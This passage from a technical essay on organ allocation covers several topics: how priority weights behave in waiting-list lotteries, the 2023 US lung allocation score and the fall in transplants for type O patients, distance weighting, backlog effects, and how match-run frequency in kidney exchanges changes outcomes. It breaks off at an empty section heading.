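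Another rule in their paper gives each class a fixed head start, as a points system does when everyone earns waiting points at the same rate and some groups get a bonus. The formulas imply that the two classes' average waits never differ by more than the head start, so its relative effect shrinks as queues lengthen. With two classes of equal size and a head start of one hour, the low class waits at most 1.4 times as long as the high class at a load of 0.95, and at most 1.06 times as long at 0.99. At light loads, when few people wait as long as an hour, the same head start is almost strict priority. In the American kidney exchange, the largest antibody bonus outweighs any realistic wait, so it gives strict priority when two otherwise equal patients compete for one kidney.

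### A list that people leave unserved

When demand exceeds supply permanently, a queue doesn't grow forever, because people die, become too ill or give up. A simple model of such a list uses the lottery above. Suppose S organs arrive each year and each goes to someone on the list by a weighted draw. A person in class i has w_i tickets. If L_j people of class j are waiting, the total number of tickets is the sum of w_j L_j over all classes. Each person in class i then receives an organ at a yearly rate of

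w_i × S / Σ w_j L_j = w_i c

where c is the rate per ticket. Everyone also leaves the list without an organ at a yearly rate of θ. The chance that the organ comes first is

p_i = w_i c / (θ + w_i c)

The supply determines c. If λ_i people of class i join each year and the list is in a steady state, the expected number of transplants per year, Σ λ_i p_i, must equal S. A higher c means more transplants in every class, so only one value of c satisfies this equation.

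For class i, the odds of getting an organ are p_i / (1 − p_i) = w_i c / θ. The odds of two classes, unlike their probabilities, are therefore always in the same ratio as their weights, so a designer can calculate the weights from the desired odds.

For example, suppose 50 people join each class every year, the weights are 4 and 1, the supply is 50 organs a year, and the leaving rate is 0.1 a year. The equation gives c = 0.05. Favored patients receive organs at a rate of 0.2 a year, twice the leaving rate, so two-thirds of them get one. The rate for the other class is 0.05 a year, half the leaving rate, so one-third of them get one. The odds of getting an organ are therefore 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4, but a favored patient is only twice as likely to get one.

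| Organs a year, for 100 arrivals | Favored class: chance of an organ | Other class: chance of an organ | Ratio of these chances | Other class's chance of leaving without one, relative to favored class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 3.5 | 1.13 |
| 50 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 95.6% | 84.4% | 1.13 | 3.5 |

When organs are very scarce, the ratio of match probabilities is close to the ratio of the weights. It falls as supply grows, because the favored class's chance can't exceed 100%. The ratio in the last column rises as supply grows. With 90 organs, the other class is 3.5 times as likely to go without one, even though favoring one class hardly seems to matter when one compares the chances of getting one. The difference in percentage points is largest in the middle, at 33 points with 50 organs, compared with 11 points with either 10 or 90.

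The last column is also the ratio of average times on the list, because in this model the chance of leaving without an organ is θ times the average wait. In the lottery for a queue that can serve everyone, the low class waited 1.5 times as long at a load of 0.5, and the ratio rose toward 4 as the load approached 1. On the overloaded list, the ratio is 3.5 when supply covers 90% of arrivals and 1.13 when it covers 10%. A weight therefore affects waiting times most when supply and demand are nearly in balance. When the load is low, there is little competition, and when organs are very scarce, most people stop waiting because they leave the list, at a rate the weight doesn't affect.

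Doubling one class's weight from 1 to 2 raises each member's chance of getting an organ from 10% to 13% when there are 10 organs, from 50% to 59% when there are 50, and from 90% to 93% when there are 90.

### How the pool changes the effect

The effect of a new weight also shrinks over time. Suppose the list in the example has run for years with equal weights and 50 organs a year, so that 250 people from each class are waiting. When the committee raises one class's weight to 4, that class holds 80% of the tickets and starts to receive 40 organs a year to the other's 10. Its members then leave the list faster, and after several years 167 of them are waiting, along with 333 people from the other class. The favored class now holds two-thirds of the tickets and gets 33 organs a year. A review after a few months would show favored patients getting nearly four times as many organs as the others,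 while one after several years would show them getting twice as many.

Each class's chance of an organ also depends on the mix of people joining. If there are still 50 organs and 100 arrivals a year, but the favored class makes up 80 of the arrivals instead of 50, its members' chance falls from 67% to 56%. The weight hasn't changed, but more of the people they compete with also have four tickets. The other class's chance also falls, from 33% to 24%. Both chances can fall while the overall share of people who get an organ stays at 50%, because more people now belong to the class with the better chance.

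If classes leave at different rates, the odds for class i become w_i c / θ_i. If members of a class with a weight of 4 die or drop out four times as fast as everyone else, they are no more likely than others to get an organ, and an auditor who looked only at match rates would infer a weight of 1.

The changing mix has different effects under other allocation rules. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to divide a fixed budget among a fixed group of people. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. Weighted prioritization reserves a share of the budget for each category. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same numbers as the lottery, with a 4-to-1 split for the reserved shares. Each cell gives the favored class's chance first.

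| Organs, and people in each class | Weighted lottery | Reserved shares | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 organs, 50 and 50 people | 16%, 4% | 16%, 4% | 20%, 0% |
| 50 organs, 50 and 50 people | 67%, 33% | 80%, 20% | 100%, 0% |
| 90 organs, 50 and 50 people | 96%, 84% | 100%, 36% | 100%, 80% |
| 50 organs, 80 and 20 people | 56%, 24% | 50%, 50% | 62.5%, 0% |

In the last row, the favored class has 80% of the reserved organs and 80% of the people, so a weight of 4 gives its members no advantage. Under reserved shares, a class's growth hurts only its own members. Under strict ranking, growth in the top class hurts the classes below it, but growth in the lower classes never hurts the top one. In the lottery, everyone who joins reduces everyone else's chance. In the third row, 22 organs go unused because the favored class has more than it needs. This is a simplification in Moon and Guha's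 model, and they note that many real systems would pass these organs on.

Moon and Guha also prove that under strict ranking, the ratio between two groups' chances can grow without limit as resources become scarce. In the lottery, it can't exceed the ratio of the weights if both groups leave at the same rate.

### What the list model assumes

The list model is an illustration, and real organ lists depart from all its assumptions. It assumes that arrivals and supply stay constant long enough for the list to settle, which takes years when people leave at a rate of 0.1 a year. It also assumes that nobody changes class. *A model for deceased-donor transplant queue waiting times*, which uses data from a Canadian liver list, instead moves patients from a regular to a priority queue as their health gets worse. People who miss out at first can then gain priority later, so the two classes' chances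 are no longer separate.

The lottery stands in for the rankings that real lists use. A ranking can behave somewhat like a lottery if it includes factors that vary from organ to organ, such as the distance between hospitals, because two patients may then swap places from one offer to the next. If the bonus for a class is larger than all this variation, the column for strict ranking is a better guide.

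The model also assumes that everyone on the list can use every organ, which is even less realistic than the uniform chance of compatibility in Okada's model. Okada suggests that a uniform chance is defensible within a medical stratum, meaning patients and organs grouped by blood type, antibodies and organ quality. Applying the list model within each stratum would also make it more realistic, but each stratum would then have its own supply and arrivals. A weight of 4 could double patients' chance of an organ in one stratum and barely change it in another.

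## Checking who is in the pool and whom they can match

The list model assumed that everybody could use every organ. Similarly, the software that predicted the effect of the March 2023 change to lung allocation in the United States did not account for blood type. This mistake hid a coming fall in transplants for patients with type O blood.

### The lung score of March 2023

Until March 9, 2023, the allocator sorted lung candidates into tiers. One tier held candidates who had the same blood type as the donor and were within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. Within each tier, the allocator ranked candidates by a score for urgency and expected survival (Weiss and Weibel, *Lung Continuous Distribution Six Month Monitoring Report*, 2023). The composite allocation score then replaced the tiers. It gave blood type a weight of 5 out of 100, and type O candidates got the most of these points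 because they are the hardest to match by blood type.

The committee in charge had considered a larger weight. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, reports that simulations from 2021 predicted higher transplant rates for type O candidates under every version of the score under consideration. The committee concluded that more weight might give these candidates too much priority.

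In the first three months, transplants to type O patients fell from 308 to 276, even though total transplants rose from 672 to 780. Their share dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%, while they still made up about half of the list. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Weiss and Weibel found that, over six months, the median wait rose from 44 days to 57 for type O candidates and fell from 46 to 23 for type B.

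### Nominal and effective weight

The 5 in the rules is a nominal weight. The allocator multiplies it by a rating between 0 and 1, so on any one attribute candidate i leads candidate j by

w × (r_i − r_j)

where w is the nominal weight and r the rating. If everyone competing for an organ has the same rating, the attribute can't affect their order, however large w is. The effective weight is the nominal weight times the spread of ratings among the people competing for the same organ.

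For blood type, the committee calculated the rating from x, the proportion of donors whose blood type rules the candidate out:

r = (100^x − 1) / 99

This curve stays close to zero until x is close to 1. About half of donors are incompatible with a type O candidate, who therefore gets a rating of 0.091, or 0.455 of the 5 possible points. A candidate would get all 5 points only if every donor were incompatible, and no blood type comes close to that. The committee used the same curve for antibodies, which do make some patients incompatible with nearly every donor, and it wanted to give the biggest boost to the people who have the most difficulty matching.

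A type O candidate therefore had a small lead, 0.41 points, over an otherwise identical type A candidate. Under the formula for urgency points that HRSA sets out, a type A candidate whom the model expected to survive 327 days of the coming year without a transplant would tie with a type O candidate whom it expected to survive all 365.

The correction of September 27, 2023 left the weight at 5 and changed the curve. It stretched the scale so that type O has a rating of 1, and replaced the 100 in the formula with 25, which makes the curve less steep. The type A candidate now has to be down to about 171 expected days to draw level. Swanner lists other curves that the committee considered, all with a weight of 5:

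| Rating curve | O | B | A | AB | O's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Same scale, less steep | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Same scale, straight line | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Stretched scale, straight line | 5.00 | 3.83 | 1.40 | 0 | 3.60 |
| Stretched scale, less steep (adopted) | 5.00 | 2.24 | 0.30 | 0 | 4.70 |

The committee could also have kept the March curve and raised the weight, but it would have needed a weight of about 55 to give type O candidates 5 points. Analysts tried weights of up to 20 and found that changing the curve generally did more for type O candidates without adding to deaths on the list.

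The effective weight also varies from one organ to the next. All four blood types compete for a type O lung, so blood type points can decide who gets it. Only A and AB candidates compete for a type A lung, so type O's 5 points have no effect there. Types A and AB differ by 0.30 points even under the corrected score.

How much an attribute counts also depends on who is in the pool. The 2023 score set aside 25 points, a quarter of the total, for candidates under 18 and for people who had once donated an organ. In the first six months, 43 of the 2,611 people who spent time on the list were under 18, and fewer than ten were former donors. Between almost any two candidates, those points make no difference, so the other attributes count for more than their percentages suggest. In a match run that includes a child, the same points matter a great deal. Weiss and Weibel report that children's share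 of first offers rose from 4.5% to 12.5%. Children's transplants rose only from 13 to 15, since a hospital can decline an offer, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

### What went wrong for type O patients

Type O lungs are scarce for type O patients only because patients with other blood types also receive them. In the six months before the change and the six months after it, about 54% of transplanted lungs came from type O donors, while type O patients made up 46% to 47% of the people joining the list. If type O patients had received every type O lung, they would have had more than their proportional share of transplants. They needed about 86% of type O lungs to get exactly that share, and they got 86% under the tiers.

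Nobody seems to have designed the tiers to do this. The old rule generally put candidates with the donor's blood type ahead of candidates with a merely compatible one. This protected type O patients far more than anyone else, because type O lungs are the only ones that patients of every blood type can use. After the rule was removed, the share of type A lungs going to type A patients fell from 98.5% to 96.1%, while the share of type O lungs going to type O patients fell from 86.0% to 72.1% over the six months. The new score removed a protection that the rules had never stated as a priority for type O, and the steep curve replaced almost none of it.

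The score also let lungs travel farther. The median distance between donor and recipient hospitals rose from 195 nautical miles to 353, so each type O lung came within reach of more urgent patients with other blood types. The effect of the greater distance can't be separated from the effect of losing the old preference in the monitoring figures, because both changes happened on the same day.

Swanner explains that the faulty simulation let candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Under that assumption, type O candidates have no disadvantage but still get the most blood type points, so it isn't surprising that the simulation predicted gains for them. The error did harm indirectly, because the committee relied on the prediction when it decided against giving blood type more weight.

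A table of simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type would have exposed the error by showing type O patients with type A lungs. Designers can run this check on any allocator before they look at predicted benefits. They should also list the groups that the outgoing rules protect implicitly, which is harder because nobody has written those protections down.

### After the correction

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*. They compared adults on the list in the roughly six months before the correction with those on it in an equal period afterward, adjusting for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate for type O candidates rose from 0.40 to 0.52 times the pre-correction rate for type A candidates.

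They also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. Type O patients would have had 57.8 more transplants, type A patients 48.5 fewer and type B patients 9.5 fewer. The researchers scaled the rates to keep the total number of transplants fixed. They didn't fix the number of deaths, but it stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.8 more among types A and B.

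The comparison is observational, and more type O donors became available from February 2024, which would have helped type O patients under any score. But Lyden and colleagues found much the same result when they used only the first four months of each period, which ended before that increase. They also noticed that, as a side effect, the transplant rate for candidates 175 cm tall fell from 1.65 to 1.42 times the rate for candidates 160 cm tall, although the points for height had not changed.

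Type O patients were not half as likely to get a lung, despite their rate of 0.52. In the first six months of the new score, the number of transplants was about 90% of the number of people joining the list. At that level of supply in the list model, a weight of 4 gave the two classes nearly equal chances of an organ but very unequal waits. The results for lungs look similar. In every period, between 80% and 95% of candidates of each blood type received a transplant, with small differences between types, while type O patients tended to wait longer, according to the minutes of the committee's October 2025 meeting (OPTN, 2025).

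The wait still matters, because people get sicker during it. Swanner found no significant difference in urgency between blood types when candidates joined the list, but type O patients had become more urgent than other patients by the time they got their lungs.

Whether type O patients do well under the corrected score depends on the comparison. Their transplant rate was higher and their death rate on the list was lower than in the two years before March 2023, but the transplant rate for other blood types rose more. The share of type O lungs going to other patients was back near its old level, at 12.7% in the first year after the correction (OPTN, 2024) and about 14.5% in the two-year figures (OPTN, 2025). Some of the other patients' gains came from lungs that type O patients can't use. For instance, the share of type A lungs going to type AB patients rose from about 1.5% to 4.9%.

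Few transplants are left to redirect to type O patients. In that first year, 288 of 3,203 lung transplants went to someone with a compatible but not identical blood type, and three-quarters of these recipients were urgent, short or under 18, or had antibodies. Giving the remaining 72 or so transplants to type O patients would have raised that group's total by less than 5%. Redirecting the other three-quarters as well would mean passing over people with a strong claim, and the analysts warned that this could increase deaths.

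By October 2025 the committee wanted to do more for type O candidates, and its chair asked whether a new curve could help them with the weight still at 5. It could help very little, because type O already had the maximum rating. The most the analysts could do was cut type A's points to zero, which would raise type O's lead over type A from 4.70 points to 5. They also simulated weights from 0% to 50%. Larger weights narrowed the gaps between blood types but didn't close them, while total deaths and median travel distance stayed stable.

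### The same problem with distance

The OPTN's board postponed that work to address "allocation out of sequence", in which the organizations that place organs skip patients on the ranked list. This weakens the effect of any weight, since points don't help a patient who is skipped. It may especially hurt type O patients, who received 87% of type O lungs when the organizations followed the list in order and 78% when they didn't.

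The board wanted lungs to travel less, hoping that easier logistics would reduce skipping. In November 2025, 12 committee members recommended leaving the score alone while they watched the trend, which was already improving (OPTN, 2025, minutes). When pressed to pick a fallback, nine chose a 15% weight on placement efficiency with a new distance curve, and three abstained. Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the fallback as an emergency measure that expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent (OPTN, 2025, vote summary). It took effect in May 2026. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation strongly opposed making it permanent because it considered the evidence insufficient (ISHLT, 2026).

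The public argument was mostly about the weight, which rose from 10 to 15. The new curve matters more. Under the formulas that HRSA published, these are the points a candidate loses by being farther away:

| Distance from donor hospital | Points lost, old score | Points lost, new score |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 400 nautical miles | 1.6 | 2.25 |
| From 400 to 1,000 nautical miles | 1.25 | 9 |

Within 400 miles, distance counts about one and a half times as much as before, in line with its new weight. Between 400 and 1,000 miles, it counts seven times as much. Blood type's nominal weight fell only from 5 to 4.72, but under the old score a type O candidate 1,000 miles away ranked above an otherwise identical type A candidate 400 miles away. Now the type O candidate ranks lower if they are more than about 295 miles farther away than the type A candidate.

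The simulations nevertheless predicted little change in the overall transplant rate for type O candidates. Both results can be right, because type O patients are about half the list, so there is usually one near the donor, and a lung that doesn't reach a distant type O patient can go to a nearby one. Averages for a large group don't show this kind of exchange. But for people compatible with very few donors, the one suitable lung may be far away. Jarrod Dalton, a Cleveland Clinic researcher quoted in RT Magazine, says that more weight on proximity may have a greater effect on patients with fewer compatible donors. A representative of the registry that analyzes the network's data had also warned the committee that the change could dilute the points for biological disadvantages.

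### Hard-to-match people accumulate

A group's share of the pool can differ from its share of arrivals, because the average number of its members waiting equals the number who join per year times the average number of years they stay. In the earlier lottery example, both classes joined in equal numbers, but the less favored class came to fill two-thirds of the list because its members stayed longer.

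This happens with lungs, though the usual statistics understate it. Type O candidates were 46.6% of those who joined the list in the first six months of the new score and 48.7% of those who spent any time on it. The second figure counts someone who waited a week the same as someone who waited all six months. In Lyden and colleagues' data, the type O share of candidates rose from 48.9% in the period before the correction to 54.1% in the period after it, which began with everyone still waiting at the end of the first.

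A designer who assumes the pool represents the people the system serves will therefore overestimate how many are hard to match, and the error grows as the allocator treats them worse. The condition of the hard-to-match patients in the pool is misleading in the same way. One proposal for the 2023 correction would have given type O candidates extra points equal to the median urgency points that type O patients had at transplant. But these patients were so urgent partly because the score had made them wait. If the correction worked, that median would go out of date, and the committee worried that it would end up "chasing" solutions. The committee preferred to use the proportion of incompatible donors, which the allocator doesn't influence.

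Because patients accumulate in the pool, a new priority also starts with a backlog. In December 2014, the United States replaced its rules for deceased-donor kidneys. The old rules gave patients with a CPRA of 80 or more 4 extra points. The new scale rose steeply to about 202 points for a CPRA of 100, compared with 1 point for a year of waiting. Patients at the very top also gained access to kidneys from farther away. Transplants to the most highly sensitized patients jumped in the first months, then declined but stayed above the old level. Transplant researchers call this a bolus effect, after a drug dose given all at once.

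As in the lottery example, the favored group shrinks once its members leave faster, but a large backlog makes the drop much steeper. Suppose 100 highly sensitized patients join a list each year, and each waiting patient dies or drops out at a rate of 0.1 a year and receives a kidney at a rate of 0.05 a year. The list eventually levels off at about 667 patients. A new rule then raises the transplant rate to 0.4 a year.

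| Time | Patients waiting | Transplants per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 667 | 33 |
| Just after it | 667 | 267 |
| One year later | 483 | 193 |
| Two years later | 372 | 149 |
| Five years later | 238 | 95 |
| Long run | 200 | 80 |

The group's yearly transplants jump eightfold, then settle at 2.4 times the old level. They have to fall, because a group can't keep receiving more transplants each year than it has new members. The priority still helps the group after the fall, since the proportion of its patients who eventually get a kidney rises from a third to 80%. The group takes an extra 233 kidneys a year from everyone else just after the change, but only 47 in the long run. A committee that judged the rule on its first year could easily decide that it had given the group too much priority, and reduce it just as the backlog was about to clear.

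### How early lung results misled

The new lung score looked safer in its first months than it did later. Weiss and Weibel report that removals from the list for death or severe illness fell from 111 in the last six months of the old system to 82 in the first six of the new one. The monthly counts were 11, 5, 14, 17, 20 and 15, which makes 30 in the first three months and 52 in the next three. Another three months like the last three would have brought the rate close to the old one. The new score may have cleared the most urgent patients off the list at the start, though monthly numbers this small also vary by chance. Late reporting can't explain the rise, since it would make the most recent months look better. The improvement was real, because death rates for blood types O and B were still lower than under the old system in the later two-year data.

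For type O patients the bias ran in the other direction, and the first three months looked worse than the next three. Subtracting the three-month figures from the six-month ones shows that they received 325 of 763 transplants in the second three months, or 43%, up from 35% in the first. Their share of type O lungs recovered from 67.5% to about 76%. Both increases came before the correction. The most likely reason is that type O patients who missed out grew sicker and so gained enough urgency points to compete. Hospitals also requested exceptions to the calculated score, which Lyden and colleagues say were disproportionately common for type O candidates. An auditor who looked only at the share of transplants would have thought the problem was resolving without intervention.

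How long to wait before judging a change depends on how fast the pool turns over. In the kidney example, about 39% of the adjustment happens in the first year. Lung patients leave the list much faster. In the first six months of the new score, there were about 3.4 departures per patient-year, counting transplants, deaths and removals for severe illness. By the same arithmetic, about 43% of the adjustment would happen in two months and a little over half in three. When committee members asked in November 2025 how soon they could reassess the new distance points, an HRSA representative said that data-backed results would take about two months.

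## Deciding how long to wait before matching

The make-up of the pool also depends on how often the allocator runs. An exchange that matches every day has few new pairs to choose from each time. If it waits a month, it can compare more combinations and may find a kidney for someone who would otherwise not have got one. Economists call a pool with many possible matches "thick". But while the pool thickens, some people leave or become too ill for surgery, and the others wait longer for a kidney.

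### Greedy and Patient matching

*Dynamic Matching Market Design* (Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan, 2014) studies this trade-off in a simple model. People join the pool at random, on average m of them per period. Any two people can swap with probability d/m, so in a pool of m people each would have about d possible partners. After a random time averaging one period, a person becomes "critical" and leaves unless the allocator finds a match at that moment. These times are exponentially distributed, so someone who has just joined is as likely to become critical tomorrow as someone who has waited for months. The loss is the share of people who leave without a match.

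The Greedy algorithm tries to match each person on arrival with anyone compatible in the pool. The Patient algorithm does nothing until someone becomes critical, and then matches that person with a random compatible partner. For large markets and d of at least 2, Akbarpour and his co-authors prove that

loss under Greedy ≥ 1 / (2d + 1)

loss under Patient ≤ ½ e^(−d/2)

Raising d from 10 to 20 roughly halves the first bound, from 4.8% to 2.4%, and divides the second by 148, from 0.34% to 0.0023%.

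In the paper's example, 1,000 people join each period and stay for one period on average. Any two can swap with probability 1/50, so d is 20. About a million people join over 1,000 periods, of whom at least 23,800 leave unmatched under Greedy and at most 23 under Patient.

The gap is this large because the two algorithms leave very different pools. Under Greedy, no two people in the pool are compatible, since the algorithm would already have matched them. Anyone who becomes critical therefore leaves without a match. The pool settles at about 33 people, where a newcomer is about as likely to find a partner as to join the pool. About 33 people therefore leave unmatched each period. Under Patient, nearly every critical person leaves with a partner, and the pool settles at about 500. The chance that none of 500 people is compatible with a critical person is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000.

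Patient matching makes people wait longer. If a period is a year, the average wait is about 12 days under Greedy and six months under Patient, where about half of the people wait until they are critical. In a hospital, that would mean operating on many patients just before they became too ill for surgery. In the comparison above, these late transplants have full value. Akbarpour and his co-authors also consider transplants that lose value with delay. With d at 20, their theorem still guarantees that Patient does at least as well as Greedy if a delay of one period reduces the value by up to about 2.5%.

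The Patient algorithm also requires knowing who is about to leave. A planner who kept 500 people waiting without this information would lose about 500 of them each period, half of everyone who joins. Akbarpour and his co-authors prove that no algorithm without it can have a loss below 1/(2d + 1), and that when d is 20, Greedy loses at most 1.42 times as many people as the best such algorithm. The main result of the published version, *Thickness and Information in Dynamic Matching Markets* (Akbarpour, Li and Oveis Gharan, 2020), is that waiting helps substantially if the planner can identify people who are about to depart, and that greedy matching is otherwise close to optimal.

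Real exchanges have only part of this information. The 2014 draft gives the example of the MELD score, which predicts three-month mortality in liver disease, but a three-month risk is much less precise than knowing when a patient will depart. Patients could report that they are about to leave, but some would exaggerate. To discourage this, the draft proposes a mechanism that tries once to match a person who reports being critical and never tries again if that fails. A transplant program seems very unlikely to adopt this.

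### Early departures

The case for waiting also depends on when people leave. Bäumler, Bullinger and colleagues (2022), in *Superiority of Instantaneous Decisions in Thin Dynamic Matching Markets*, keep the rest of the model but change the distribution of departure times. If everyone stays for at least one period, they prove that

loss under Greedy ≤ e^(−d / (2 ln 2))

When d is 20, this is less than one person in a million. If everyone stays for exactly one period, Greedy's loss falls from more than 2% to almost nothing, even though the average stay is the same as in the earlier example. The result doesn't depend on waiting being harmful in itself.

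The change arises because Greedy mainly loses people who leave soon after joining. In rough numbers, about 35 people are waiting under Greedy, and about 500 of the 1,000 newcomers in a period match with one of them, so each person waiting is matched at a rate of about 14 per period. If a period is a year, a match takes about 25 days on average. About 7% of people would leave within 25 days under the exponential distribution, compared with none if everyone stays for a year.

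Bäumler and colleagues also find in simulations that Greedy and Patient lose the same share of people when everyone stays equally long, so Patient's extra waiting achieves nothing. But their guarantee for Greedy is weak if the minimum stay is short. With d at 20 and a minimum stay of a tenth of a period, the upper bound on the loss is 24%, which is too high to be useful.

An exchange should therefore look at how many people leave soon after joining, as well as at the average stay. *A Learning-Based Hybrid Decision Framework for Matching Systems with User Departure Detection* (Zhou, Zhu and Shen, 2026) proposes doing this continuously, with a system that uses recent records to estimate the distribution of departures and then chooses Greedy or Patient for the next period. The paper reports that immediate matching tends to do better when many people stay a long time, and that delay does better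 when most leave quickly and a few long stays raise the average.

In all these models, every match is worth the same. In *Dynamic Matching with Abandonment*, Arnosti, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) let the value of a match depend on who is in it, and assume that the planner does not know when anyone will leave. They prove that a fixed priority list for each type of person, applied on arrival, can achieve at least half the value that a planner with perfect foresight would achieve. No policy without foresight can guarantee more. Half is the worst case, so a good list may do much better. The lists have to be well designed, because a rule that accepts any compatible partner may use a scarce partner in a match of little value. A newcomer who finds nobody acceptable waits, and the potentials mentioned earlier are one way to decide who is acceptable.

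### What kidney exchanges gain by waiting

In *Dynamic Kidney Exchange*, Ünver (2010) assumes that every day of waiting counts as a loss and that nobody leaves unmatched. If exchanges are limited to two-way swaps, the best policy is to carry out as many as possible as soon as they become available. This is because hard-to-match pairs accumulate, so an easy-to-match new pair usually finds a partner already waiting.

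Larger cycles can make it worthwhile to hold some pairs back. An A-B pair (type A patient, type B donor) can complete a three-way cycle with a B-O pair and an O-A pair, or it can wait to swap with a B-A pair. Ünver's rule reserves pairs of one of these two types, A-B or B-A, for swaps with the other, and also uses them in other cycles only once the number waiting passes a threshold. The rest of the pool doesn't have to wait. Barkel and colleagues report that in another model with three-way cycles, where far fewer pairs were compatible, a short wait for everyone did lead to significantly more transplants.

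Ashlagi, Bingaman and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of match-run frequencies on the number of transplants and waiting times*, simulated different intervals between match runs using records from two American programs, one serving many hospitals and one serving a single hospital in San Antonio. In their standard simulation, a new pair or altruistic donor joins every two days, and those from the multi-hospital program stay for 420 days on average if unmatched. The researchers tried intervals from 2 to 120 days, each with three sets of priority weights. The sets gave patients with a CPRA of at least 98 a weight of 1.05, 2 or 10, compared with 1 for patients below 80.

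Longer intervals didn't increase the share of patients who got a transplant under any of the weights. With the multi-hospital data, the share fell once the interval exceeded one or two weeks. Raising the weight on highly sensitized patients helped them more than waiting longer did, but fewer patients with low sensitization got a transplant.

Ashlagi and colleagues explain the result using a pair with a type A patient and a type O donor. If the patient has few antibodies, the pair can usually swap at once with one of the many O-A pairs already waiting. If the patient's antibodies rule out all of those donors, another month of arrivals probably won't include a suitable one either, so delaying other people's matches for this patient gains little.

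*Impact of Matching Frequency in Kidney Paired Donation* (Ashlagi, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) had found much the same with 473 pairs from the National Kidney Registry. Matching daily or monthly gave the same number of matches, and matching yearly gave less than 10% more. Few people would accept making everyone wait up to a year for that gain.

In 2017, the American programs typically matched daily or weekly, while Britain, the Netherlands and Australia matched every three months and Canada every four. Competition between American programs may have encouraged frequent runs, and some people worried that this reduced the number of transplants. The simulations suggest that it didn't, and that the quarterly programs should try matching more often. However, the 2018 paper measures the number of transplants, and it notes that less frequent runs might improve the quality of matches.

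Recruiting more pairs is a better way to thicken the pool than waiting. In the 2018 simulations, a higher arrival rate raised the share of patients who got a transplant and shortened their waits, with little further benefit beyond about 350 to 700 pairs a year. A thicker pool can do harm where people have to search for their own matches. *Higher Market Thickness Reduces Matching Rate in Online Platforms* attributes a 15.4% fall in travelers' confirmation rate on a rental platform to a doubling of the market, which made searching harder. A kidney exchange avoids this problem because a computer does the searching.

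### Matching hearts in batches

Heart allocation normally deals with one donor at a time. In *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) simulate waiting for several donors before matching any of them. This is possible only for brain-dead donors, whom they assume doctors can keep stable for 48 hours. The allocator waits until it has a full batch or until 48 hours have passed since the first donor. It then chooses the set of matches with the most predicted life-years gained.

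| Month in 2019 | Life-years gained, one donor at a time | Change with batches of 2 | Batches of 3 | Batches of 4 | Batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,544 | +7 | −3 | +37 | +39 |
| February | 1,890 | −16 | −3 | +19 | +20 |
| March | 1,848 | +20 | +33 | +55 | +57 |

Batches of two and three made little difference and sometimes lost life-years. Batches of five gained between 20 and 57 life-years a month, or 1% to 3%. The gains were probably small partly because each heart already has many possible recipients on the waiting list. Batching helps mainly when two hearts compete for the same patient. It can also do harm, because the allocator still ignores what its choices leave for the next batch.

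The evidence for these improvements is weak, though Anagnostides and colleagues call them considerable. Each figure comes from a single simulated month in which hospitals accept every offer. In a related experiment where hospitals could decline, repeated simulations of the same month under one policy had standard deviations of 30 to 46 life-years, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. The simulator also keeps patients stable if they got a heart in reality but the simulated policy passes them over, so it probably understates the harm a two-day delay would do to the sickest patients.

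### How the interval changes the force of a weight

A priority weight can affect a choice between people only if they are in the same match run. Suppose a child with a weight of 2 and an adult with a weight of 1 each join an exchange on a random day of a 30-day month. Both can swap only with the same third pair, which also joins on a random day. Everyone stays until they are matched or the month's last run is over.

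| Runs in the month | Child's chance of the swap | Adult's chance of the swap | Implied weight of the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (daily) | 68% | 32% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 78% | 22% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7 |
| 1 (monthly) | 100% | 0% | no limit |

With daily runs, the adult gets the swap if both the adult and the third pair join before the day the child joins. With a monthly run, all three are present and the child always gets the swap. The number of transplants is the same in every row, so a committee that looked only at the total would see no effect from changing the interval. The implied weight of 2.2 for daily runs is close to the stated weight only by coincidence, since a stated weight of 1.01 or 100 would give the same table.

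The interval matters much less when many people are already waiting. If ten children and ten adults are waiting for a type O kidney, a child will get the next one whether the exchange runs daily or monthly. This fits the simulation by Freedman and colleagues, in which the survey weights strongly affected hard-to-match pairs even though the allocator ran every day. A shorter interval reduces the effect of priorities mainly among people who would find a match quickly anyway.

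*On Matching and Thickness in Heterogeneous Dynamic Markets* (Ashlagi, Burq and colleagues, 2016) analyzes priority for hard-to-match people in an exchange that makes two-way swaps on arrival and where nobody leaves unmatched. This priority shortens their waits if they are a minority of those who join, but has no significant effect if they are the majority. This is probably because easy-to-match people then find partners almost at once, leaving few in the pool for hard-to-match people to be placed ahead of. A longer interval would keep more easy-to-match people in the pool, so the same priority could have an effect.

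Real exchanges are less clear-cut because patients wait for different reasons. Many of the patients who accumulate in the pool have few antibodies but need a type O kidney, and they compete with sensitized patients. This is probably why the antibody weights in the 2018 simulations still had an effect when matching ran frequently, partly by disadvantaging the patients with few antibodies.

Changing the interval between runs can also change the weights directly. The British exchange gives 50 points for each earlier run, which adds up to 200 a year with quarterly runs and would add up to 600 with monthly ones, while the highest antibody score would stay at 50. The American waiting points build up by the day, so they wouldn't change. With monthly runs, Britain would have to reduce the points per run to about 17 to keep the same balance.

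### Who bears the delay

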